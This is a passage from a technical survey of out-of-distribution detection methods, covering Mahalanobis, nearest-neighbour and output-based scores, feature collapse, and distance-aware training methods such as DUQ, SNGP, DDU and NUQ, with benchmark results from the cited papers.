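Up to a constant and a factor of 2, this is the logarithm of a ratio between two densities, like the ratio of a model's likelihood to an image compressor's. Suppose two equally common classes have means at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and a variance of 1 in each direction. Over both classes, the variance is 5 along the first axis and still 1 along the second. A deviation along the second axis therefore adds the same amount to M<sub>c</sub> and M<sub>0</sub>, and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Whatever the second coordinate is, the relative score is −0.8 when the first coordinate matches either class mean and 4 when it is halfway between them.

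This removes noise, but it can also make an atypical input look typical. The point (2, 10) is ten standard deviations from the nearest class mean, yet its relative score is −0.8, the same as at the centre of the class.

These are the AUROCs from several near-OOD tests by Ren and colleagues:

| In-domain data, OOD data and network | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
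| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, trained from scratch | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| Genomic sequences, trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10, fine-tuned vision transformer | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.923 |
| User requests in text (CLINC), fine-tuned BERT | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.970 |

The correction helped the networks trained from scratch but slightly hurt the two large pretrained networks after fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning leaves few features that fail to separate the classes, so there is little to correct. With the first network, they also replaced the normal distributions with normalising flows, which can fit much more complicated shapes. The relative score's AUROC was then 0.783, lower than the 0.810 it had with normal distributions.

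Another remedy is to adjust the covariance matrix itself. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) does this with a ResNet-18. It reports an average AUROC of 0.69 for the plain Mahalanobis score and 0.80 after the adjustment, on the near-OOD tests for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *OpenOOD*, a standard benchmark.

### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

If the features of a class form two clusters or a curved band, their mean may lie where there are no examples. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that the features of each class failed a normality test. Their method assumes no particular shape for the features. It scales every feature vector to length 1, stores the vectors of the training images, and scores a new input by the distance r to its k-th closest stored vector.

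This distance is closely linked to a density estimate. A ball of radius r around x contains k of the n training examples, so it holds a share k/n of them. Dividing by the ball's volume gives

p̂(x) = k / (n c<sub>d</sub> r^d)

where c<sub>d</sub> is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. A kernel estimator with a sharp edge fixes the radius and counts the examples, while this estimator fixes the count and measures the radius. For Old Faithful at 4 minutes, setting k = 27 gives a radius of about 0.25 minutes and the same estimate as before, about 0.50 per minute.

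In high dimensions, the estimated density p̂ is too sensitive to r for its values to be useful. In 2,048 dimensions, a 1% increase in r lowers p̂ by a factor of 1.01^2048, or about 700 million, and getting the density right to within 10% would require knowing r to within about 0.005%. But a detector only needs to rank inputs, and because p̂ always falls as r grows, ranking them by r gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by p̂. Scaling the vectors to length 1 puts them on a sphere with one dimension fewer, which hardly changes the calculation.

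The estimated densities can still rank inputs differently from the true densities. The error bound that Sun and colleagues cite includes the term (k/n)^(1/(d−1)). For k = 1,000, 1.2 million training images and 2,048 features, this term is 0.997, and halving it would take about 10^616 times as many images. The bound is looser than necessary if the features lie near a surface with few dimensions. On a 20-dimensional surface, a 1% change in r changes the density by only about 22%. However, if the number of dimensions varies from place to place, equal distances no longer mean equal densities. The case for the method therefore depends on experiments.

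Those experiments showed that scaling the vectors to length 1 is essential. Detectors are usually compared by their miss rate, which papers call FPR95. It is the share of OOD inputs that a detector misses when its threshold flags 5% of in-domain inputs. On ImageNet, scaling reduced the miss rate by 61 percentage points, because in-domain images tended to have longer feature vectors. For example, two vectors of length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees are 10 apart. A vector of length 3 at an angle of 80 degrees to one of them is only 9.9 from it, so it looks closer even though its direction differs more. After scaling, the distances are 1.0 and 1.29.

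The method also worked with far fewer stored images. Using a random 1% of ImageNet's training set and reducing k from 1,000 to 10 changed the average miss rate only from 54.7% to 54.3%. This is plausible given the formula for p̂, because k/n stays the same and so r should too.

Sun and colleagues also compared kNN with older detectors on the same CIFAR-10 features, which came from a network trained to place images of the same class close together. The miss rate was 11% for kNN, 52% for the one-class SVM and 65% for an isolation forest. They fixed the SVM's ν at 0.5, but a different value might have worked better.

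Nearest-neighbour methods have a known weakness in high dimensions called hubness. *CORE* (2026) describes it as a few training points becoming the nearest neighbours of disproportionately many other points, which can make OOD inputs look close to the data.

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The final layer computes one number per class, the logit ℓ<sub>c</sub> = w<sub>c</sub> · z + b<sub>c</sub>, and the class probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. Three common scores use only these numbers:

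- **Highest probability:** u(x) = −max<sub>c</sub> p(c | x)
- **Maximum logit:** u(x) = −max<sub>c</sub> ℓ<sub>c</sub>
- **Energy:** u(x) = −log Σ<sub>c</sub> exp(ℓ<sub>c</sub>)

Suppose a classifier gives an image of a dog the logits 10 for "dog" and 5 for "cat", and gives an image of a screwdriver 3 and −2. Both images get a probability of 0.993 for "dog". The maximum logit is 10 for the dog and 3 for the screwdriver, and the energies are −10.007 and −3.007, so both scores rank the screwdriver as less typical. These scores depend on the overall level of the logits, while the probabilities do not. The negative energy is always within log C of the maximum logit, where C is the number of classes, so the two scores usually behave alike.

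All three scores depend on the features only through the logits. A network with 10 classes and 512 features has 10 logits, so the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any of them. *CORE* calls this a fundamental blind spot because such scores can't detect a near-OOD image with confident logits. A distance can respond to a change in any of the 512 directions, so it also responds to irrelevant variation.

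### Memory, computation and tuning

The table shows approximate requirements for ImageNet and a ResNet-50, with 1.2 million training images and four bytes per number. Sun and colleagues measured the times, which include running the network.

| Score | Extra memory | Extra multiplications per image | Time per image | What to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | none | almost none | 7.0 ms | nothing |
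| Mahalanobis | 25 MB | 6 million | 35.8 ms | nothing |
| kNN, all images | 10 GB | 2.5 billion | 10.3 ms | k |
| kNN, 1% of images | 100 MB | 25 million | 7.0 ms | k and sample size |

The maximum logit takes no more computation than the energy score. The Mahalanobis distance probably took a long time because of how it was implemented, since its formula needs far less arithmetic than a full nearest-neighbour search.

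Output scores also need no training data. Companies often release a network without the images they trained it on, and then nobody else can compute the class means or store the neighbours. The two distances also differ in how easy they are to maintain. Lee and colleagues add a new class by computing its mean and updating the shared covariance matrix. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that the stored set for kNN does not shrink to a fixed-size summary, and that updates usually mean maintaining a searchable index.

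Distance-based scores can also be worth the extra effort outside OOD detection. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, used about twenty scores to undo rotations and other distortions by searching for the transformation that makes an image look most typical. A distance-based score worked best on each of four data sets of characters, sketches and 3D shapes, though it wasn't the same score each time.

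### Which score wins where

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 40 methods on ImageNet under common rules and found that none was best across all data sets. For CIFAR-10, the benchmark's near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, while its far-OOD images show digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the division is partly circular, because the benchmark counts data sets as near-OOD if detectors do poorly on them. A further test adds blurred or otherwise altered images of the known classes, which a detector should accept, and all current methods did much worse on it.

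Which detector works best also depends on the network. This table gives average miss rates in percent; a detector that flags inputs at random would miss 95%. The two studies used different OOD data sets. The last column gives results for the Mahalanobis score on feature vectors scaled to length 1, a method Müller and Hein call Mahalanobis++.

| Training data and network | Source | Highest probability | Energy | kNN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
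|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Sun and colleagues | 57.7 | 38.0 | 29.2 | 37.9 | – |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (75.1% accuracy) | Sun and colleagues | 67.0 | 58.4 | 54.7 | 87.4 | – |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (80.9% accuracy) | Müller and Hein | 72.0 | 95.9 | 67.8 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ImageNet, SwinV2-B | Müller and Hein | 43.4 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B16 (augreg) | Müller and Hein | 46.5 | 33.7 | 54.3 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
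| ImageNet, average of 44 networks | Müller and Hein | 52.7 | 53.0 | 48.9 | 42.5 | 34.9 |

The ranking of the scores differs sharply between the two ResNet-50 rows. Mahalanobis is the worst of four scores on one network and the best of five on the other, while energy goes from second place to worse than chance. The OOD images explain part of this, but the networks also differ, as their accuracies show. *CORE* found output scores the most consistent across architectures. Müller and Hein's results fit that finding better for the highest probability, whose miss rate ranges from 27% to 72%, than for energy, whose miss rate ranges from 23% to 96%.

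Averages can mislead even for a single network. On the less accurate ResNet-50, kNN beats energy on average only because it misses 11% of texture images, while energy misses 54%. Energy misses fewer images on the other three data sets, which show plants and animals, scenes, and places.

Müller and Hein trace the failures of the plain Mahalanobis score to the lengths of the feature vectors. If the features were normally distributed with a shared covariance, the lengths within each class would be nearly constant. In SwinV2-B, they vary widely within and between classes, and images with short vectors get low scores whether they are in-domain or not. Many of the simplest synthetic images, such as plain black ones, have short vectors. The detector failed 10 of 17 tests on such images with the plain score, but none after the vectors were scaled to length 1.

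Scaling improved the Mahalanobis score on 41 of the 44 networks, and on 30 of them Mahalanobis++ beat every other method tested. The relative score averaged 41.8% without scaling, hardly better than the ordinary distance, and 38.9% with it. Müller and Hein show that scaled features follow a normal distribution more closely along individual directions. But scaled features have length 1, so they lie on the surface of a sphere and have no density in the full feature space. The score therefore cannot be a density there, even though it detects OOD inputs better than the unscaled score.

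Distance loses much of its advantage when the OOD images are most similar to the known classes. SSB-hard, one of the near-OOD data sets for ImageNet, contains 49,000 images from 980 other categories. With SwinV2-B, energy misses 48% of them, Mahalanobis++ 62%, and both kNN and plain Mahalanobis more than 80%. On NINCO, a smaller near-OOD set that researchers checked by hand for in-domain images, Mahalanobis++ is ahead again and misses 31%, against 38% for energy. The SSB-hard result needs some caution, because its categories come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection on which this SwinV2-B was pretrained, so the network had probably already learned something about these objects.

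On CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis++ also had the lowest average miss rate over eight networks, at 44%, compared with 51% for kNN, 53% for the plain Mahalanobis score and 56% for the maximum logit. But the quality of the features mattered more than the choice of score. Mahalanobis++ missed 73% with a ResNet-18 and 19% with a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

Two papers from 2026 build on this method. *Representation Trajectories Matters* uses Mahalanobis++ as its recent baseline, alongside the standard baselines of highest probability and kNN. *MM++* returns to using several layers, but joins their scaled features into one vector and computes a single distance.

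*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) scores an input partly by the variance of its distances to all the class means. An in-domain image is usually close to one mean and far from the rest, while an OOD image is far from all of them. If the squared distances to four means are 1, 9, 9 and 9, their variance is 12, but if they are 7, 9, 9 and 9, it is 0.75. MahaVar gave the best results of all methods tested on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the best among Mahalanobis-based methods on CIFAR-10. Kim and Yoon's explanation assumes that all class means are equally far apart, which is impossible for 1,000 classes in the 768 dimensions of the vision transformer ViT-B. The difference in variance between in-domain and OOD images is smaller in that case.

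Modified output scores work very well for older convolutional networks. ReAct limits unusually large features before computing the energy score, and SCALE rescales the features. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) report in *Catalyst* that, with an ImageNet ResNet-50, energy misses 57% of far-OOD images, ReAct misses 31% and SCALE misses 22%. Their method multiplies the score by a factor computed from the feature maps before the network averages them over the image. Combined with ReAct, it misses 17%.

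These gains do not carry over to every architecture. In *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026), SCALE misses 98% of far-OOD images with Swin-B, a transformer, which is worse than flagging images at random. The highest probability misses 61% and kNN 69%, although kNN has the better AUROC, 0.87 against 0.82. Adding a multiple of each feature's standard deviation across the image to its average reduces kNN's miss rate to 37%. With these features, kNN worked best for Swin-B and for ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, while energy-based scores such as SCALE worked better for ResNet-50 and three other older networks.

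Near-OOD images remain difficult for the new output scores too. *Catalyst* reports only a marginal improvement over SCALE in telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, which it attributes to the similarity of the two data sets' features.

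## Training features so that distance carries information, from 2020

Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores use the features a classifier has already learned. Ordinary training only penalises mistakes on the known classes, so a network can discard the information that would reveal an unfamiliar input. From 2020, several groups changed training so that different inputs would keep different features.

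### Feature collapse in two dimensions

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, describe a problem with two measurements, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. Apart from a little noise, the label is the sign of x<sub>1</sub>, so the best classifier ignores x<sub>2</sub>. Suppose the network computes only the feature h(x) = x<sub>1</sub>. In the input (1, 1000), x<sub>2</sub> is a thousand standard deviations from its mean, but the feature is the same as for the ordinary input (1, 0). Any score based on this feature, even a perfect estimate of the feature density, therefore gives both inputs the same value. Mapping clearly different inputs to nearly the same features is called feature collapse.

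Collapse can also be partial. The features (x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>/1000) lose no information, but they place the odd input at (1, 1), about 1.0 from the mean of the positive class at (0.8, 0). The ordinary input (2, 0) is 1.2 from that mean, so plain distance ranks it as less typical than the odd one. The Mahalanobis distance still places the odd input about a thousand standard deviations from the mean. It can correct for a squeezed direction, but neither it nor a supervised probe (a classifier trained on labelled in-domain and OOD features) can restore a direction missing from the features.

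Whether a detector should flag (1, 1000) depends on what x<sub>2</sub> means. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that an extreme value matters if x<sub>2</sub> is a medical measurement, but not if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The labels are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to decide whether to flag the input. Forcing a network to keep information about x<sub>2</sub> may also make classification harder.

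### Distance awareness and the two-sided condition

A chatbot trained on weather questions will also receive questions about other topics, and its training data contain no information about how to label those. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) derives the prediction that minimises the worst-case loss in this situation. It is a weighted average of the model's own prediction and a uniform one, and the model's weight is the probability that the input is in-domain. If a two-class classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 but the picture has only a 20% chance of being in-domain, this average gives "dog" a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58.

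This requires estimating how far an input is from the training data. Liu and colleagues call a model distance aware if some summary of its prediction, such as the entropy or variance, is a monotonic function of that distance. They define the distance as the mean squared distance to the training inputs, which equals the squared distance to their mean plus a constant. By this definition, a 3-minute eruption of Old Faithful would be more typical than a 4-minute one, even though 3-minute eruptions are rarer. Their method avoids this problem because it depends mainly on nearby training examples.

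An ordinary classifier is not distance aware, since its confidence depends on the distance to the boundary between classes and can approach 1 far from all data. To change this, the last layer must respond to distances between features, and these must in turn reflect distances between inputs. The requirement on the features h is the bi-Lipschitz condition:

L<sub>1</sub> ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L<sub>2</sub> ‖x − x′‖

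for all inputs x and x′, with L<sub>1</sub> above zero. The lower bound prevents the network from merging distant inputs, and the upper bound prevents it from tearing apart close ones. The feature h(x) = x<sub>1</sub> violates the lower bound, because (1, 0) and (1, 1000) are 1,000 apart but have the same feature.

The lower bound cannot hold for all possible images, because any continuous map from 3,072 pixel values to 512 features gives some different images the same features. It can hold only on a smaller set, such as a low-dimensional surface near the photographs, and an unfamiliar image may lie off that surface. The condition also depends on how we measure distance between images. Liu and colleagues want a distance that reflects meaning, and argue that the condition usually leads to one. But Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*,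 object that in practice the methods use ordinary Euclidean distance, which they consider meaningless for images.

### Gradient penalties, residual connections and spectral normalisation

Van Amersfoort and colleagues encourage the condition by adding a penalty to the training loss:

λ · (‖∇<sub>x</sub> Σ<sub>c</sub> K<sub>c</sub>(x)‖² − 1)²

Here K<sub>c</sub>(x) measures how close the features of x are to the centre of class c, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages gradients that are either too steep or too flat. A one-sided penalty would discourage only steep gradients, so a constant function, which maps all inputs to the same point, would incur no penalty. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, networks with a one-sided penalty or no penalty gave confident predictions in some regions far from the data, but networks with the two-sided penalty did not.

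However, a gradient has only one direction at each point. The function x<sub>1</sub> has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so it would incur no penalty even though it ignores x<sub>2</sub>. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call their explanation of why the penalty helps speculative.

With residual connections, we can prove limits on how much a block changes distances. A residual block adds a correction g(x) to its input x, so its output is x + g(x). Suppose that when the input changes, the correction changes by at most α times as much, with α below 1. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two outputs is then between 1 − α and 1 + α times the distance between the inputs, so two different inputs can't have the same output.

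Spectral normalisation keeps the correction weak. At every training step, it estimates the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down if that factor exceeds a chosen limit. This takes much less computation than the gradient penalty.

The bounds multiply from block to block, so they become loose in a deep network. With α = 0.5 and 12 blocks, the network may shrink one distance by a factor of about 4,000 and stretch another by a factor of 130. The bounds therefore prevent different inputs from mapping to the same point, but give little guarantee that distances remain comparable. The proof also covers only blocks that add their unchanged input to their output, while image networks usually include some blocks that reduce the input's size. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds a network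 that is bi-Lipschitz by construction and uses it in place of the gradient penalty.

### DUQ: distance to learned class centres

Van Amersfoort and colleagues used the gradient penalty in a method called DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification). It replaces the usual output layer with one centre e<sub>c</sub> per class and computes

K<sub>c</sub>(x) = exp(−‖W<sub>c</sub> f(x) − e<sub>c</sub>‖² / (2nσ²))

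where f(x) is the feature vector, W<sub>c</sub> is a learned matrix, n is the length of the centre vector and σ sets the scale. Training pushes K<sub>c</sub> towards 1 for the correct class and towards 0 for the others, and each centre follows a moving average of its class's features. The score is u(x) = −max<sub>c</sub> K<sub>c</sub>(x). These values don't have to add up to 1, so a screwdriver can get 0.03 for "dog" and 0.01 for "cat".

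With CIFAR-10 as training data and SVHN as OOD data, DUQ had an AUROC of 0.861 without the gradient penalty and 0.927 with it, compared with 0.906 for an ordinary classifier and 0.933 for an ensemble of five. Using class centres alone therefore made detection worse than with an ordinary classifier. Adding the penalty made it better, but lowered classification accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. With clothing images as training data and handwritten digits as OOD data, the penalty made little difference. The AUROC was 0.948 without it and 0.955 at best, and strong penalties reduced the AUROC.

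Training DUQ took about as long as training five ordinary networks, but running it took only 25% longer than running one. Training is also unstable with many classes. Mukhoti and colleagues could not get DUQ to converge on CIFAR-100. Neither could Postels and colleagues, who blame noisy class centres, but other groups did report results on that dataset.

DUQ also can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The blurred dog lies between the cat and dog centres, far from both, so it can get the same score as the screwdriver. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, therefore treats DUQ's score as a measure of total uncertainty.

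### SNGP: a Gaussian process as the last layer

Liu and colleagues combined residual connections and spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process as the last layer, and called the method SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process). A Gaussian process treats an unknown function as random. Its values are strongly correlated at nearby points and nearly independent at distant ones. SNGP uses the correlation exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2) between the function's values at features h and h′. Before training, the variance is 1 everywhere. If we knew the function's value exactly at one point, the variance at distance r from it would fall to 1 − exp(−r²), which is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3.

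An exact calculation for 50,000 training images would involve a matrix with 2.5 billion entries. SNGP approximates it in three steps:

1. Pass the features through 1,024 cosine functions with fixed random weights, to get a vector φ. The inner products of these vectors approximate the correlations above.
2. Train an ordinary linear layer on φ to produce the logits.
3. For each class, compute the matrix V = (I + Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>) φ<sub>i</sub>φ<sub>i</sub>ᵀ)<sup>−1</sup>, where the sum runs over the training examples and p<sub>i</sub> is the predicted probability of that class. The variance of a new input's logit is φᵀVφ.

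Every training example reduces the variance for inputs with a similar φ, so an input that resembles none of them keeps a high variance. The final prediction averages the class probabilities over the plausible logits, which makes it less confident where the variance is high. The variance depends on more than density, however, because training examples have different weights. An example with p<sub>i</sub> = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, while one with p<sub>i</sub> = 0.99 has a weight of only 0.01.

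Liu and colleagues tested each component on CLINC's user requests, with the language model BERT. The AUROC was 0.897 for the ordinary network, 0.922 with spectral normalisation alone, 0.941 with the Gaussian process alone, and 0.969 with both. SNGP also had a higher area under the precision-recall curve than an ensemble of ten networks (0.880 against 0.862) and took about a fifth of the computing time.

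### DDU: one normal distribution per class

Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether the special output layers were necessary at all. Their method, DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), trains a residual network with spectral normalisation and an ordinary output layer. It then passes the training set through the network once and fits a normal distribution to the features z of each class c:

q(z) = Σ<sub>c</sub> π<sub>c</sub> N(z; μ<sub>c</sub>, Σ<sub>c</sub>)

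where π<sub>c</sub> is the class's share of the data. The score is −log q(z). Unlike the 2018 Mahalanobis score, DDU gives each class its own covariance matrix and adds up the contributions of all classes.

Mukhoti and colleagues use the density to measure epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the ordinary class probabilities to measure aleatoric uncertainty. Where the density is low, the class probabilities should not be trusted. They keep the density model separate from the classifier because the mixture that best fits the features may not give the best class probabilities.

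They compared the methods on a Wide ResNet-28-10, averaging over 25 runs. The table gives AUROCs, with the training dataset named before the slash and the OOD dataset after it.

| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, one network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 | – | – |
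| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.789 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
| Entropy, ensemble of five | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.830 |
| Mutual information, ensemble of five | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.770 | 0.828 |

DDU beats the other single-network methods in every column. It roughly matches the ensembles, except with CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where it does much better. Its lead over SNGP is substantial when the OOD images come from SVHN but only 0.002 when they come from CIFAR-100. DUQ does worse than the entropy of an ordinary network in all three of its tests.

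A simple density model was therefore enough, but the contribution of spectral normalisation is less clear. On ImageNet-O, which contains objects outside ImageNet's usual classes, DDU had an AUROC of 0.713 with a ResNet-50, compared with 0.624 for the mutual information of an ensemble of three. With VGG-16, which has neither residual connections nor spectral normalisation, DDU reached only 0.543 and the ensemble 0.606. Mukhoti and colleagues take this as support for regularised features. But VGG-16 differs from a ResNet in other ways too, and they note that residual connections may help even without spectral normalisation.

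They also tested whether DDU separates the two kinds of uncertainty, using active learning, in which the model repeatedly selects examples for a person to label next. The pool contained 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. A model that selected inputs by the entropy of its class probabilities never got above about 50% accuracy, presumably because it kept selecting ambiguous digits. A model that selected them by DDU's density reached 70% after 240 labels. DUQ and SNGP did much worse than DDU.

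### Turning feature density into counts

DDU produces a density and a set of class probabilities but has no rule for combining them. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, combine the two by treating density as a number of observations. Their network maps each input to a short vector z, usually with far fewer entries than a classifier's features, and fits a normalising flow to each class. If class c has N<sub>c</sub> training examples, an input gets

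β<sub>c</sub> = N<sub>c</sub> · p(z | c)

pseudo-counts for that class. Adding 1 to each count and dividing by the total gives the class probabilities, as if the model had started with one imaginary example of every class.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs. The blurred dog has a density of 0.01 under both classes, so it gets 50 pseudo-counts for each. The probability of "dog" is then 51/102, or 0.5. The screwdriver has a density of 0.000001 under both classes, so it gets 0.005 pseudo-counts for each. The probability of "dog" is again 0.5, but the total is 2.01 instead of 102, which indicates that the screwdriver is unfamiliar rather than ambiguous.

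Each density integrates to 1, so the pseudo-counts integrate to the number of training examples, and the model can't be certain everywhere. The pseudo-counts aren't literal counts, though, because they depend on the scale of z that training happens to produce. Doubling the scale of a six-dimensional z would divide every density, and so every pseudo-count, by 64.

Charpentier and colleagues tested the method on tabular data with 49 measurements per example, leaving two classes out of training as OOD data. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.887 with the total pseudo-count, compared with 0.506 for an ensemble. Without the flows, it fell to 0.312. For a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data, the total pseudo-count scored 0.777, lower than the 0.802 from the same model's highest class probability.

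The short vector makes density estimation feasible again but leaves less room for information that classification doesn't need. Postels and colleagues found that the method trained stably only with vectors of about ten entries or fewer, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 52%, compared with 61% for an ordinary network.

### NUQ: separating the uncertainties with a kernel

*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues, 2022) derives both uncertainties from the chance of a wrong prediction. Its method, NUQ, works on the features of a trained network. It estimates the probability q of "dog" as the share of dogs among the training examples near x, giving closer examples more weight.

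Even a classifier that knew q exactly would be wrong with probability min(q, 1 − q), which is the aleatoric part. Using an estimate q̂ adds at most 2|q̂ − q| to that probability. If the estimation error is normally distributed with standard deviation τ, the average of |q̂ − q| is τ√(2/π). The total score is therefore

u(x) = min(q, 1 − q) + 2√(2/π) · τ, where τ² = C · q(1 − q) / (N · p(x))

N is the number of training examples, p(x) here is the density of the features, and C depends on the kernel. The second term of u(x) is the epistemic part, and its variance τ² has the same form as the formula linking low density to ignorance about labels.

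Suppose the blurred dog has q = 0.5 and effectively 400 neighbours. Then τ is 0.025, the aleatoric part is 0.5 and the epistemic part is 0.04. For a screwdriver with q = 0.9 and effectively one neighbour, τ is 0.3, the aleatoric part is 0.1 and the epistemic part is 0.48.

When all the neighbours belong to one class, the estimate of q is exactly 0 or 1, and the formula gives an epistemic part of zero no matter how far away the neighbours are. An implementation therefore has to keep the estimate away from 0 and 1. The derivation also assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same outside the training data, which makes little sense for a screwdriver when the only labels are cat and dog.

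With CIFAR-100 as training data, the best version of NUQ used a mixture of normal distributions for p(x), as DDU does, and the two performed almost identically, with AUROCs of 0.897 and 0.896 on SVHN. On ImageNet, a kernel density estimate worked better. NUQ's AUROCs on two OOD data sets were 0.995 and 0.824, compared with 0.801 and 0.741 for DDU. One set contains unfamiliar objects and the other drawings and other artistic versions of familiar ones, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which results belong to which set. Kotelevskii and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's features are too complicated for one normal distribution per class. They also report that NUQ works well enough without spectral normalisation.

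### Can these scores predict mistakes?

A score that detects OOD inputs well doesn't necessarily show which predictions are wrong. Postels and colleagues tested this on corrupted photographs, which still show the known classes but are harder to recognise. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and applied 15 corruptions, such as noise and motion blur, at five levels of severity. They also trained networks to label every pixel of simulated street scenes at midday, and tested them as the sun went down and it began to rain.

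Calibration usually means that predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Most of these scores aren't probabilities, so Postels and colleagues instead measured how well a score ranks wrong predictions above right ones. The AUROCs in this table are for separating wrong predictions from right ones, not OOD inputs from in-domain ones. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with different random units switched off each time.

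| Score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, one network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – |
| Posterior network | 0.784 | 0.743 | – |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

DDU came last in every column and was worse than chance on the street scenes. Postels and colleagues conclude that scores based only on distances or densities in feature space are unsuitable when calibration matters. They describe SNGP as the only one of the new methods that consistently beat the entropy of an ordinary network, although it was 0.001 behind on the street scenes.

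The result is plausible because the features contain information that is irrelevant to whether a prediction is right. For example, an image of a dark street can be atypical even though the road is easy to recognise, and the label of a blurred dog can be uncertain even if the image is typical.

DDU can be partly defended because the comparison tested its density alone. The full method uses the density to decide whether to trust the class probabilities and the entropy to find ambiguous inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues also found that DDU identified wrongly labelled pixels better than an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout on Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs, but these were ordinary test images, so the finding doesn't contradict the poor results under shift. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later paper on SNGP, recommends giving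 equal importance to an input's distance from the training data and from the decision boundary. SNGP's prediction reflects both, which may explain why it did better than the other new methods.

Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of the regularisation in small fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, and tested them on rotated digits. For DUQ, a stronger gradient penalty went with a worse ranking of mistakes (correlation −0.83). Spectral normalisation showed no clear benefit either. Stronger regularisation clearly improved the ranking only for a method that trains the features so that the input can be reconstructed from them, which preserves information without prescribing distances. These results may not carry over to deep residual networks.

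### Do tighter clusters help?

When distance to a class centre is the score, training that pulls each class closer to its centre can also merge unfamiliar inputs with the class, even though it leaves more empty space for OOD inputs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that this happened to DUQ on CIFAR-10, where varied images of one class had to share a centre and detection was poor without the gradient penalty.

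Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested centre loss, an extra training term that pulls every feature vector towards the mean of its class. The features came from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the score combined a Mahalanobis distance with two other measures. Centre loss raised the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them from 2.5 to 7.5, and accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4%. But the average AUROC for detecting house numbers, CIFAR-100 classes and random noise fell from 0.948 to 0.937.

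That is weak evidence that centre loss does harm, because the comparison used only one training run of each version. In five runs with centre loss, the average AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0085, not much less than the difference of 0.012. Ray also trained the final score on some real SVHN images, so the test doesn't show how centre loss affects a detector trained only on in-domain data.

Other results suggest that tighter classes can help detection. Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method missed far fewer OOD images on CIFAR-10 with a network trained to place images of the same class close together than with an ordinary one. That training also pushes different classes apart, so tightness alone may not explain the gain. Ray cites 2022 work by Haas and colleagues in which scaling features to length 1 made classes contract earlier in training and improved detection.

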